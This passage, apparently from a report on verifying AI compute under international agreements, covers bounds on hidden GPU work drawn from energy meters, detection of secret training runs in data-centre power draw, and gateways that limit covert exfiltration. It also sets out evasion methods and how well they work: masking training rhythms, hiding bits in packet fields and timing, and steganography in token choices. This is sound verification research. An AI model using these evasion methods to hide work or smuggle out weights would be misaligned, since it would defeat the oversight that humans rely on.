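Kimpson and colleagues measured the bands on an A100 with 80 GB of memory.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation, in 16-bit numbers | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
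| Lowest energy per hidden operation, in 8-bit integers | 0.51 pJ |
| Overhead | 59.8 to 101.0 W, a band of 41.2 W |
| Published peak rate, 16-bit | 312 trillion operations per second |
| Published peak rate, 8-bit | 624 trillion operations per second, so γ = 2 |

The declared band comes from measurements of matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, memory arrangement and type of value. The format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the values by 1.88 and the memory arrangement by 1.04. Across all formats, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, almost 25-fold. The much narrower band in the table applies only if the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers.

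The overhead estimate uses 25 power readings taken with no declared work running. The lowest was 62.9 W, on a GPU that no program had started to use, and the highest was 96.2 W, just after a heavy job. The estimate extends this range by 5% at each end to allow for measurement error.

The estimate of the minimum energy for hidden work comes from adding known amounts of extra computation to a fixed ten-second period and measuring the rise in total energy. Multiplying zeros in 8-bit integers used the least energy. This computes nothing useful, so the estimate deliberately errs toward overstating how much work a prover could hide.

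Putting these values into the formulas gives

s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2/(0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

h = (2 − 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42

hidden share ≤ (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16.

The same result can be expressed in watts. At 42% utilisation, the GPU performs about 131 trillion declared operations a second. The verifier's uncertainty is 143 W for the power these operations use and 41 W for the overhead, or 184 W in total. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough power for about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, which is 1.16 times the GPU's peak rate of 312 trillion.

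The share can exceed one because it is measured against the GPU's capacity in 16-bit operations, while the hidden work uses 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast. Hidden work that took the free 58% of the GPU's time could therefore perform 1.16 times as many operations as the GPU could perform in the full time using 16-bit operations.

Above 42% utilisation, the meter doesn't lower the limit on hidden work. The chatbot, for example, needs 60% of its GPUs' capacity, so free time already limits hidden work to 0.80, below the energy limit of 1.54. The meter is more useful on lightly used GPUs. At 10% utilisation, it lowers the limit from 1.80 to 0.47, and on a GPU declared idle, from 2 to 0.26.

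Even these lower figures may be too optimistic for a chatbot, because the declared band comes from matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic units busy, while decode is limited by memory. Kimpson and colleagues measured a factor of 1.04 for the effect of data location, but they expect a far larger effect for memory-limited work, which would widen the band.

### How close the limit is to reality

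The figure of 1.16 assumes that the prover achieves the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy use for hidden work. Perhaps no real program can do all three at once. The calculation also uses published peak rates, but the test programs reached only 247 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 308 trillion 8-bit ones, so 8-bit work ran only 1.25 times as fast. With those rates, the worst case would be 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues kept the higher figure because a prover with better software might get closer to the published peaks.

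Kimpson and colleagues also measured a lower limit by running hidden work worth 0.41 of the GPU's capacity on another A100, without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. Declared utilisation was 21.6%, for which the formula allows 0.72. The experiment shows that hiding work is possible in practice, not only under pessimistic assumptions. Under the conditions they measured, the most that a prover could hide on this GPU is between 0.41 and 1.16.

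### Adding assumptions

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far the bound falls if the verifier knows or assumes more. Each row in the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The chatbot column applies the same formula to a GPU at 60% utilisation.

| Added knowledge or assumption | What changes | Worst case | Chatbot at 60% | Needs the clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the meter and the declared format | – | 1.16 | 0.80 | No |
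| The verifier re-runs declared work to measure its energy | Declared band narrows from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Hidden work is like the transformer blocks tested | Lowest hidden energy rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 0.064 | Yes |
| The GPU is never in its lowest idle state | Overhead band narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 0.052 | Yes |

If the verifier re-runs the declared job on its own hardware and measures the energy, the prover can no longer benefit from uncertainty about the values or the energy needed to process them. The remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the verifier's GPU and the prover's. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues assumed a gap of 0.05 pJ. They did not measure the gap between different types of GPU. If it were 0.2 pJ, the worst case would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

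Considering only useful hidden work lowers the limit on hidden computation the most, but it gives the verifier no new information. It assumes that the prover wants to do something useful, and that useful work needs at least as much energy per operation as the examples tested. Those examples were two configurations of one layer from the language model Pythia-6.9B, converted mostly to 8-bit integers and run on real text. Each operation needed about five times as much energy as multiplying zeros. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computation needs this much, so a prover with a method that uses less energy could exceed the 0.071 limit.

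**Narrowing the overhead.** The lowest overhead reading came from a GPU that no program was using. A GPU running declared work, and hidden work in the remaining time, cannot be in that state, so such readings can be left out, which raises the bottom of the band. Even then, uncertainty about the overhead accounts for about 70% of the final 0.059. If a trusted on-site instrument measured the overhead directly, the worst case would fall to 0.030.

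A verifier might instead assume only that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable if the concern is secret training of a leading model, because they don't think 8-bit integers are practical for training one. The worst case then falls from 1.16 to 0.66 with the meter alone, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution. The drop to 0.66 is the only one of these improvements that doesn't require the clock speed.

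### The missing clock reading

The prover may have run a job at a different clock speed and voltage from the verifier's re-run. GPU voltages vary by roughly 10% in either direction, and since energy depends on the square of the voltage, the energy per operation can differ by a factor of (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5. A verifier that doesn't know the prover's clock speed has to allow for that whole range. The worst case is then about 1, compared with 1.16 from the meter alone, so re-running the work achieves little.

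In a later paper, Kimpson writes that the bound "tightens sharply" once the verifier can re-run declared work. That is true only if the verifier also knows the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for measuring or fixing that speed is ready for use. They suggest that the GPU could sign its own clock readings, the data centre could lock all clocks at an agreed speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the radio signal that a circuit gives off at its clock frequency.

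Existing monitoring tools don't solve the problem. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service collects readings from data-centre GPUs through a program on the operator's own server, so it has the same weakness as other on-chip telemetry. A treaty could easily specify a clock speed, but the verifier would still need a way to confirm that the prover kept to it.

The 1.16 is also less certain because Kimpson and colleagues were not allowed to set the clock on the shared computer they used, and it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz while they measured the declared band. A prover could choose a lower clock speed and voltage. If that reduced the lowest energy per declared operation by a factor of 1.5, from 1.10 to 0.73 pJ, the worst case would rise to about 1.28, even if hidden operations took as much energy as before. The 1.16 is therefore the worst case only for the conditions they tested.

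### If the declared work did not run

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the declared work ran, because it treats that work's energy and time as already spent.

Suppose a prover declares that a GPU was 100% utilised. If this is true, the GPU had no time for hidden work, so the bound is zero. If the declared job never ran, the whole GPU was available, and the verifier would accept more than enough energy use to keep it busy with hidden work. The bound is then 2, the most the GPU can physically do with 8-bit numbers. Both cases can produce the same meter reading, because the hidden work can use the energy that the verifier attributes to the declared job.

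Partial substitution has a smaller but still considerable effect. If a share x of the declared operations never ran, and each would have needed energy r, the limits become

energy: s·h + b + x·h·r/q

time: (1 − (1 − x)h)γ.

For the chatbot at 60% utilisation, a verifier who can re-run its work and knows the clock speed can limit hidden work to 0.32 of the GPU's capacity if all the declared work ran. If a tenth of the declared work didn't run, the limit rises to between 0.45 and 0.58, depending on how much energy the missing operations would have used. The limit rises by more than the 0.06 of capacity that the missing work would have taken, because the energy for one declared operation is enough for two to four of the hidden operations that use the least energy.

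Skipped work matters more when the limit is tighter. With every assumption in the table applied, the chatbot's limit is 0.052, and skipping a tenth of the declared work would raise it to between 0.08 and 0.10. A verifier relying on a limit of about 5% therefore has to be confident that nearly all the declared work was done.

Random spot checks can provide some of that confidence. After 60 clean checks, the shortfall could still be as large as 5% (at 95% confidence), which could add as much as 0.13 to the chatbot's limit of 0.32. About 3,000 clean checks would reduce the possible shortfall to 0.1%, which would add less than 0.003.

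Recomputation causes the same problem here as in compute accounting, even with a perfect replay. The meter responds to every operation the chip executes, so the declaration has to include repeated operations. If a training run has a declared utilisation of 60%, a third of which is recomputation, a prover that found a way to avoid the recomputation would get exactly the same weights. Its log would pass every check, but its true utilisation would be only 40%. For a verifier who can re-run the work, the limit on hidden work would rise from 0.32 to at least 0.75.

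So the energy bound cannot establish completeness without a strong check on correctness. A better meter would not make up for a weak check, because Kimpson and colleagues already assume a perfect meter.

### From one GPU to a data centre

The measurements come from one GPU model, one driver version and one computing cluster. The formula applies to other chips, but a verifier would have to remeasure the bands for each type.

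The energy readings also came from a counter inside the GPU, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not when the prover controls the machine. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so Kimpson and colleagues used the 5% figure it gives for power readings on much older GPUs. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which tested more than 70 GPUs, found that the built-in power sensor on the A100 and H100 measures power for only a quarter of the running time. It is not clear whether the energy counter has the same fault. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the risk by running steady work for about 1.5 seconds at a time, much longer than the sensor's 0.1-second cycle.

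An external meter would avoid the gaps in the sensor's coverage, but it would record losses in the power supply and, depending on where it is installed, the energy used for cooling. Both vary, which would widen the overhead band. If they added another 20 W of uncertainty per GPU, the worst case with re-execution would rise from 0.34 to about 0.46.

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole data centre. A prover with many GPUs can choose how to spread the declared work among them, and a shared meter shows only the total. Suppose one A100 is declared fully busy and another idle. With separate meters, the busy GPU has no free time and the idle one has a limit of 0.26, so the average limit is 0.13 per GPU. If they share one meter, uncertainty about the busy GPU's energy can cover enough hidden work to run the idle one at its full 8-bit rate, and the average rises to 1.0. So a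 cheap meter at the building's entrance could be much less informative than thousands of separate ones.

In a cluster of 10,000 A100s, each with its own meter, limiting the hidden share to 0.059 would still allow about 2.2×10²³ hidden operations in a fortnight, around 70% of the number used to train GPT-3. That amount may be acceptable under an agreement that restricts only the largest training runs, but the estimate depends on every assumption in the table, including the clock reading that nobody can yet provide.

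The bound uses only total energy, not moment-to-moment changes in power. In the model, the energy per operation and the overhead can vary freely within their bands, so those changes give no further information about how many operations ran. Real GPUs can't change their power draw arbitrarily, and Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who accounted for this could get a tighter limit. The pattern of power use over time can also help determine whether a data centre is training a model, a separate question that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied with simulated power readings.

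## Looking for training in a data centre's power draw

Training makes a data centre's power draw rise and fall at regular intervals, and a verifier can look for this pattern without knowing how much energy each operation needs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach on simulated readings from a single meter for a whole facility. The verifier owns the meter and chooses its settings, while the prover controls everything behind it. The test is narrower than a check for completeness, because it checks only whether a large training run has replaced the declared inference.

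### Why a training cluster pulses

In ordinary large-scale training, all the GPUs work through each step together. Each processes a share of the batch, then they pool their gradients, and none can start the next step until the pooling is finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports from production data that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that power on an H100 drops by 80% within milliseconds.

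Because the GPUs are in step, their power swings add up. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing of one H100 at 667 W as seen from the grid, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 GPUs. If their power draw rose and fell at unrelated times, most of the swings would cancel out, and the total would grow only with the square root of the number of GPUs, to about 0.2 MW.

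GPUs that serve a chatbot are mostly unsynchronised, because users send requests at different times and each GPU moves between prefill, decode and waiting as requests arrive and finish. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that inference may run on smaller groups of synchronised servers, so the load fluctuates less.

### Tracking a rhythm that drifts

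The rhythm of training varies because every step waits for the slowest GPU, and one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for hours. The power draw therefore lacks the sharp peak at one frequency that a steady rhythm would produce. To deal with this, Kimpson and colleagues use a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that finds the most plausible path of a slowly changing frequency through noisy readings.

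The tracker cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (Hz). It then scores each frequency by the logarithm of its strength relative to the median for that frame. Here is an invented example with four frames and four frequencies:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
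|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 Hz | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.94 Hz | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.88 Hz | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.81 Hz | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Picking the highest score in every frame gives a total of 12, but that path moves six rows, and the tracker subtracts a point for each row moved, leaving 6. The path through 0.81, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.94 Hz has scores totalling 11 and moves only two rows, so it ends with 9, the best possible result. The score of 3 at 1.00 Hz is probably noise, since a real rhythm would not jump there and back within seconds.

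A full recording has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The tracker avoids trying them all by keeping only the best path to each cell. For example, the best path to 0.88 Hz in frame 2 comes from 0.81 Hz and scores 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. The tracker extends these paths one frame at a time, then divides the highest final score by the number of frames.

A recording of inference also has a best path, but that path only connects random fluctuations. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

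### The best possible detector

A lower threshold catches more training but raises more false alarms, so a fair comparison of detectors must use the same false-alarm rate for each. The Neyman–Pearson optimum is the highest detection rate any detector can reach at a given false-alarm rate. A detector reaches it by flagging the readings with the highest ratio of probability under training to probability under inference.

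Suppose a meter could show only three patterns. Pattern A appears in 80% of training recordings and 1% of inference recordings, B in 15% and 9%, and C in 5% and 90%. A verifier who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate should flag only A, which catches 80% of training. Flagging one in nine B recordings instead would produce the same false-alarm rate but catch less than 2% of training.

Kimpson and colleagues approximated this optimum by comparing each recording with the average frequency patterns of simulated training and simulated inference. This benchmark detected every unconcealed run. A real verifier would not know those patterns as exactly, so the benchmark is useful only for judging the tracker's performance.

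### Results without concealment

The simulated facility gives 90% of its peak power allocation to one main job, either a large training run or declared inference. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Kimpson and colleagues generated 200 five-minute recordings of each kind and set the threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate.

The tracker caught every training run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted most. It was never more than 4 percentage points below the benchmark. A simpler search for a peak at a fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% at a level of drift where the tracker caught every run.

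The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because each average covers a full cycle of a 1 Hz rhythm and cancels it out. If the meter filters out fast changes before sampling, it needs about 3.4 readings a second.

Some existing monitoring equipment is too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), by Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, describes a Meta system that polls critical equipment as often as every three seconds. Grid operators' synchrophasor instruments, which typically report 30 times a second, would be fast enough.

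### What hiding the rhythm costs

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to disguise the training run, across 46 settings. The tracker still detected training in at least 95% of recordings at 43 of those settings. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid training in most recordings. The table compares two versions of this disguise, one that raises the average batch size and one that leaves it unchanged.

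| Result | Average batch raised | Average batch unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings missed | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute to reach the same loss | 267% | 93% |

Neither version makes the GPUs process data more slowly. The extra cost arises because the model learns less from the same data. In the formula Kimpson and colleagues use, an optimiser step on a batch of size B makes a fraction

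B/(B + Bₙ)

of the progress that a step on unlimited data would make, where Bₙ depends on how noisy the gradients are. In their experiments, a normal step used 8 small batches and Bₙ was about 14. A step eight times as large would therefore use eight times the data for only about 2.3 times the progress.

The 93% penalty was measured on a language model with 30 million parameters, trained on 400 million tokens of text. Retuning the training settings reduced it to 81%. The penalty for a leading model could be quite different, because both the batch size and Bₙ vary between training runs.

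Kimpson and colleagues recovered some of the missed recordings with a better detector, which adds up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one. Detection rose from 28% to 36% for the version that leaves the average batch unchanged.

### From five minutes to a day

At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute recording, an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. To judge a whole run, Kimpson and colleagues combine successive recordings. For each, they find p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference recordings that score at least as high, and convert it into

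e = 1/(2√p).

The verifier multiplies these values together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A score that only 1% of inference recordings reach gives e = 5, and five of those in a row give 3,125. A median score (p = 0.5) gives about 0.7, which lowers the product. At an honest facility, e averages no more than 1, so the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. This guarantee assumes that false alarms in different recordings are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

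Weak evidence can therefore accumulate until the test catches a run that most individual recordings miss. But some runs left almost no trace in any recording because of their basic rhythm. For 25 of the 200 runs with an unchanged average batch, the evidence did not grow on average, so even a month of watching would probably not expose them.

Detecting a hidden run within a day limits how much training it can do. With the 93% penalty, a day of hidden training on all of the chatbot company's 4,000 GPUs would equal about 7×10²² operations of normal training, less than a quarter of what GPT-3 took.

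### Simulated and measured power

The training half of the simulation comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In their model, power drops by about 30% in each cycle, at a rate near 1 Hz, compared with an 80% drop on a single H100. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves. They made it deliberately noisy but did not check it against measurements, so the false-alarm rate is the least certain result. A real verifier would have to set the threshold using witnessed recordings from the facility, as with the signature check on a single GPU.

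Field data confirm that training's rhythmic power swings reach the grid. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) analysed measurements of a 100 MW AI training load served by the utility Dominion Energy. The load pulsed at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz, and its pattern could change completely every few days. The measurements cover declared training, so they can't be used to estimate how often a detector would mistake inference for training.

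Dominion's 0.4 Hz rhythm lies within the tracker's search range but below the 0.5–1.5 Hz that the simulation assumes for large runs. Other runs may be slower still. For example, the 6.2-second steps of Llama 3.1 405B correspond to 0.16 Hz, below the search range, though shorter cycles within each step might still be visible. The verifier could also search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

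### Less synchronous and distributed training

Some training methods let GPUs update the model without waiting for one another. Choukse and colleagues note that this avoids the power swings but can make training less accurate or slower to converge. They still urge developers to explore less synchronous methods, because large swings can damage generators and destabilise the grid. The signal could therefore weaken even if nobody is trying to deceive a verifier.

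Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers on simulated recordings of asynchronous training, and the classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of them. The simulation represented asynchrony as a single rhythm that drifts and slips. GPUs out of step with one another would also produce a smaller combined swing in power draw, which the test did not cover.

Limits on the links between GPUs could have a similar effect. In a cluster divided into 78 pods, each pod might keep its own rhythm. If the pods were out of step, their combined swing in power draw would be about as large as that of nine synchronised pods. A meter on each pod would avoid this loss of signal.

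Training spread over several sites can produce matching patterns at each site. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes an index that measures how much of the variation at several substations follows one common pattern. The index would be about 25% for four independent loads of similar size and 100% for four perfectly synchronized loads.

A run that uses only a small part of a facility is harder to assess. The tracker caught every run even when the main job's share of peak power fell to 20%, but in that simulation the remaining power went to other training and fine-tuning jobs with their own rhythms. In a separate test with unrelated work, the classifiers caught every run that made up half the load. Neither test shows whether a verifier would notice training on 10% of a chatbot cluster.

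### Power smoothing

Data centres already have reasons to flatten their power draw. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the utility Southern Company limits a facility's power fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW. That range includes every frequency the tracker searches.

A data centre can comply by storing energy during the low-power phase and releasing it during the high-power phase. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's GB300 racks hold about 65 joules per GPU for this purpose. That would cover a 650 W swing for a tenth of a second. The batteries and filters in *EasyRider* can spread a sudden drop in power over 30 seconds or more. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load entirely. They suggest placing the meter between the storage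 and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to move closer to the chips.

Another way to smooth the power draw is to give the GPUs filler calculations while they wait for data. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses from a region-scale Meta cluster and slowed training by less than 3%. Moving the meter doesn't help, because the GPUs themselves draw steadier power. In the simulation, the tracker still detected every run when power in the low phase was raised, so a faint rhythm may be enough to reveal training. Meta measured how well its software smoothed the load but did not test it against a tracker.

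Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that inference does not create the same power fluctuations as training. An agreement could therefore require facilities that declare only inference to switch off power smoothing. The verifier would still need a way to confirm that it was off.

### Hidden work without a training rhythm

Undeclared inference does not produce a training rhythm. A prover could run a secret model for its own staff, or generate text for reinforcement learning, and the power draw might look just like the declared chatbot's. Many small, unrelated training jobs would also be hard to detect, because their rhythms would partly cancel out. On a single A100 drawing about 370 W, the training rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts.

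Some legitimate workloads also draw power in a regular rhythm. In the simulations, the classifiers flagged as training at least 97% of recordings of inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and at least 97% of recordings of a GPU power controller switching back and forth. On real A100s, the controller cycles at 0.31–0.45 Hz, which overlaps with the rhythm of Dominion's training load. Kimpson and colleagues expect these cycles to partly cancel out across a large cluster, while the power swings from synchronised training add up.

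If a facility declares a training run, that run's rhythm in the power draw is no longer suspicious. A second, hidden run might add another rhythm, but the verifier would have to work out which run produced each rhythm and how much computation each run involved. The total energy could help, but it only loosely limits the amount of computation.

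## Limiting what hidden work can send out over the network

Hidden inference can look the same as a declared chatbot on a power meter, but its answers are no use to the prover until they reach somebody outside the data centre. A verifier can therefore accept that some hidden work may run and concentrate on limiting the data that leaves the building.

Limiting network traffic restricts what hidden work can send out, but it doesn't stop the work from running. It also can't show that the declared jobs are all that ran, because a job that sends nothing out leaves no trace at the network boundary. The limit is more effective when the prover wants a large result than a small one. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, while the finding that one training method beats another fits in a single bit.

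Two proposals from 2026 would limit what hidden work can send out. Cankaya and colleagues include their traffic-hashing taps in a gateway that also removes places where a message could be hidden. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a limit on how much outgoing information can go unexplained.

### Recording all traffic at the boundary

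The gateway would sit on every link into the cluster, just behind the point where the data centre decrypts traffic from the internet. It would work as follows:

1. The gateway rewrites the parts of each packet that the prover could have chosen freely, and evens out the timing.
2. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups. The verifier receives the hashes, and the prover keeps the contents and notes which requests and answers each hash covers.
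3. When the verifier challenges a hash, a secure facility rebuilds the packets from the prover's records, checks them against the hash and replays the declared job.

The design depends on physical monitoring to ensure every cable out of the cluster passes through a gateway. It also assumes that most of the traffic comes from serving language models to outside customers. A verifier can recompute the text these models produce from the model and the prompts, but other traffic is harder to explain. A cluster whose declared job is training also sends out checkpoints. If replay left one bit unexplained in each of Llama 3.1 405B's weights, a single checkpoint could carry about 50 GB of hidden data. Real links also carry file transfers, remote logins and other customers' data. MIRI's system overview lists as an open question whether a verifier can require that inputs explain all of this outgoing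 traffic.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. They assumed the service sends every token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, and that the gateway hashes each one. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes (PB) of hashes, and the prover would have to keep 1,260 PB of data. Hard drives for the prover's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

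Hashing each token separately would also let the verifier guess the contents, because a model has only perhaps 200,000 possible tokens. Hashing 100 packets at a time prevents this and cuts the verifier's storage from 200 PB to 2 PB.

### Closing covert channels

A covert channel carries information through something that wasn't meant to carry it. Network packets offer many such channels. For example, when a computer opens a connection, it labels its end with a port number, which it can largely choose. Choosing between two port numbers conveys one bit, so 1,000 connections a second can carry about 10 MB a day. Hashing the contents of the packets would not reveal this.

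The gateway therefore replaces port numbers and similar fields with random values and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right computer. Engineers call a device that rewrites traffic this way an active warden. The replacement values must be unpredictable, because attackers can hijack connections whose numbers they can guess. Neither side may choose the values, or it could use them as a covert channel.

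A coin-flip protocol solves this. The prover's device and the verifier's device each commit to a random number, and then both reveal their numbers. The gateway compares the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random if at least one side chose its number at random. The devices prepare these values in bulk, so packets don't have to wait for them.

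A prover could also use timing to send a message, through the gaps between packets or the order in which packets from different connections leave. To hide the gaps, the gateway holds packets for a few hundredths of a second or less and releases them on a fixed schedule. To hide the order, Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending a fixed number of packets per connection in each time window, with the connections in a fixed order. The only timing the prover could then use is when connections open and close.

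The prover can also cut some answers short and blame faulty hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from failure rates in Llama 3's training that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 hardware failures a day. If the prover controlled where each answer stopped, it could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,000 bits a day. The gateway could interfere with this by adding false failures.

The gateway does not limit covert messages into the data centre. Customers' prompts can contain anything, so the prover can use them to send instructions or data to a hidden job. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

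### Avoiding a chip that both sides must trust

Because the gateway handles the prover's secrets, the prover fears that the verifier's equipment will send out more than hashes. The verifier fears that the prover's equipment will falsify the hashes. According to MIRI's overview, nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

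Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters, which avoid the need for such a chip. In the simplest kind, two glass fibres are fused so that light from one also enters the other. A splitter contains no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

One splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that the hash processor sends to the verifier. The prover computes the same hashes from its own records to check whether anything else is being sent. The hashes also pass through a device that the prover controls, which evens out their timing so that the verifier's processor can't use it to signal. Another splitter after that device lets the verifier's processor confirm that the prover hasn't changed the hashes. Each side therefore relies on its own processors and on glass splitters that both can inspect.

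Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built an active warden for links that fast by reprogramming a network switch, but one party had to trust the switch. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Ulyssean and Amodo have prototyped physical network taps, a simpler component. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

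### Measuring unexplained information

Cleaning the packets leaves one large covert channel, the text of the answers. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and a prover could encode a message in those choices. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking content is called steganography.

Entropy measures how much a message of this kind can carry. If a token has probability p, seeing it conveys −log₂ p bits of information. The entropy of a choice is the average over all the possible tokens:

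H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Suppose a model's next token is "blue" with probability 50%, "grey" with 25% and "clear" with 25%. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. On average, a prover can hide up to 1.5 bits in this choice without changing how often each word appears. But if the verifier knows the seed of the random number generator, it can work out that the model should have picked "grey". Only one token is then acceptable, so the entropy is zero.

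The ICML workshop proposal builds on this. All traffic passes through a "verifier interlock", which records commitments to it in encrypted form. The verifier occasionally picks a random output, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for hidden information. The verifier can count every mismatch as information that might belong to a hidden job, so it doesn't have to decide whether each small one is rounding noise or cheating.

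*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how small the remainder can be for a company that fears a thief has taken over its servers and is sending out the model's weights inside answers to customers. The researchers recomputed answers with the original seeds and found that about 98% of tokens had only one plausible value. At the other 2%, rounding differences could change which token was chosen. If there were always two equally acceptable tokens at those points, an answer could carry 0.02 bits of hidden data per token. This low figure also assumes, among other things, that the recipient doesn't know the seed.

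Their main test makes no such assumption. For each position, it counts the tokens the verifier would accept and takes the base-2 logarithm, so if the verifier would accept four tokens, the thief could send at most two bits. Suspicious but not clearly wrong tokens count for more bits, and clearly wrong ones count for the maximum of about 17, because the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues applied the test to four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real chatbot prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens.

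For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, a thief could send out data at less than 0.5% of the maximum rate if the check's false-alarm rate is 0.01%. A one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days to send out through a service with 1,000 GB of traffic a day, instead of about one day. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% into about 0.1 bits per token.

This result came from ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues say it is still unknown how many near-ties a thief could produce by choosing prompts carefully. They also assume trustworthy logs and a trustworthy verification server, which a company can set up for itself. Under an international agreement, however, the owner of the servers is the suspect, so the logs have to come from the taps and someone other than the owner has to secure the recomputation. A prover that could choose the seeds freely would have another way to influence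 the text, so the seeds should come from a fixed rule or a joint coin flip.

### Three ways to recompute in confidence

To explain an output, somebody has to run the model on the prompt, and both are secret. The workshop proposal gives three options:

| Who recomputes | Where | What protects each side |
|---|---|---|
| The prover | An enclosure that the verifier controls | The prover keeps its secrets on its own machines, and the verifier can stop anyone outside from supplying the answers |
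| The verifier | An enclosure that the prover controls | The verifier can rely on its own machines, and the prover can stop them from sending secrets out |
| The prover, with a zero-knowledge proof | Anywhere | The proof reveals no secrets, and the verifier can check it without trusting the prover's machines |

MIRI's overview describes how a verifier could use a machine it doesn't trust. A small, simple device that the verifier does trust sends the machine the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claimed. The device then compares the machine's result with the claimed output. If the machine has no access to the claimed output, it has to do the calculation to match it.

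A verifier's machine inside the prover's enclosure needs particularly strict limits on what it can send, because it works on weights and customers' data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. In MIRI's design, the prover, the verifier and a third party each run separate machines on the same data, and a verdict leaves the enclosure only if all the machines agree. A machine could still leak one bit at a time by deliberately disagreeing, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

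They would also need a procedure for handling mismatched hashes, because either a stray bit flip or an attempt to cheat can produce one. MIRI points out that treating every error as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but that cheating would not be deterred if the verifier accepted every excuse.

### How long different results would take to leave

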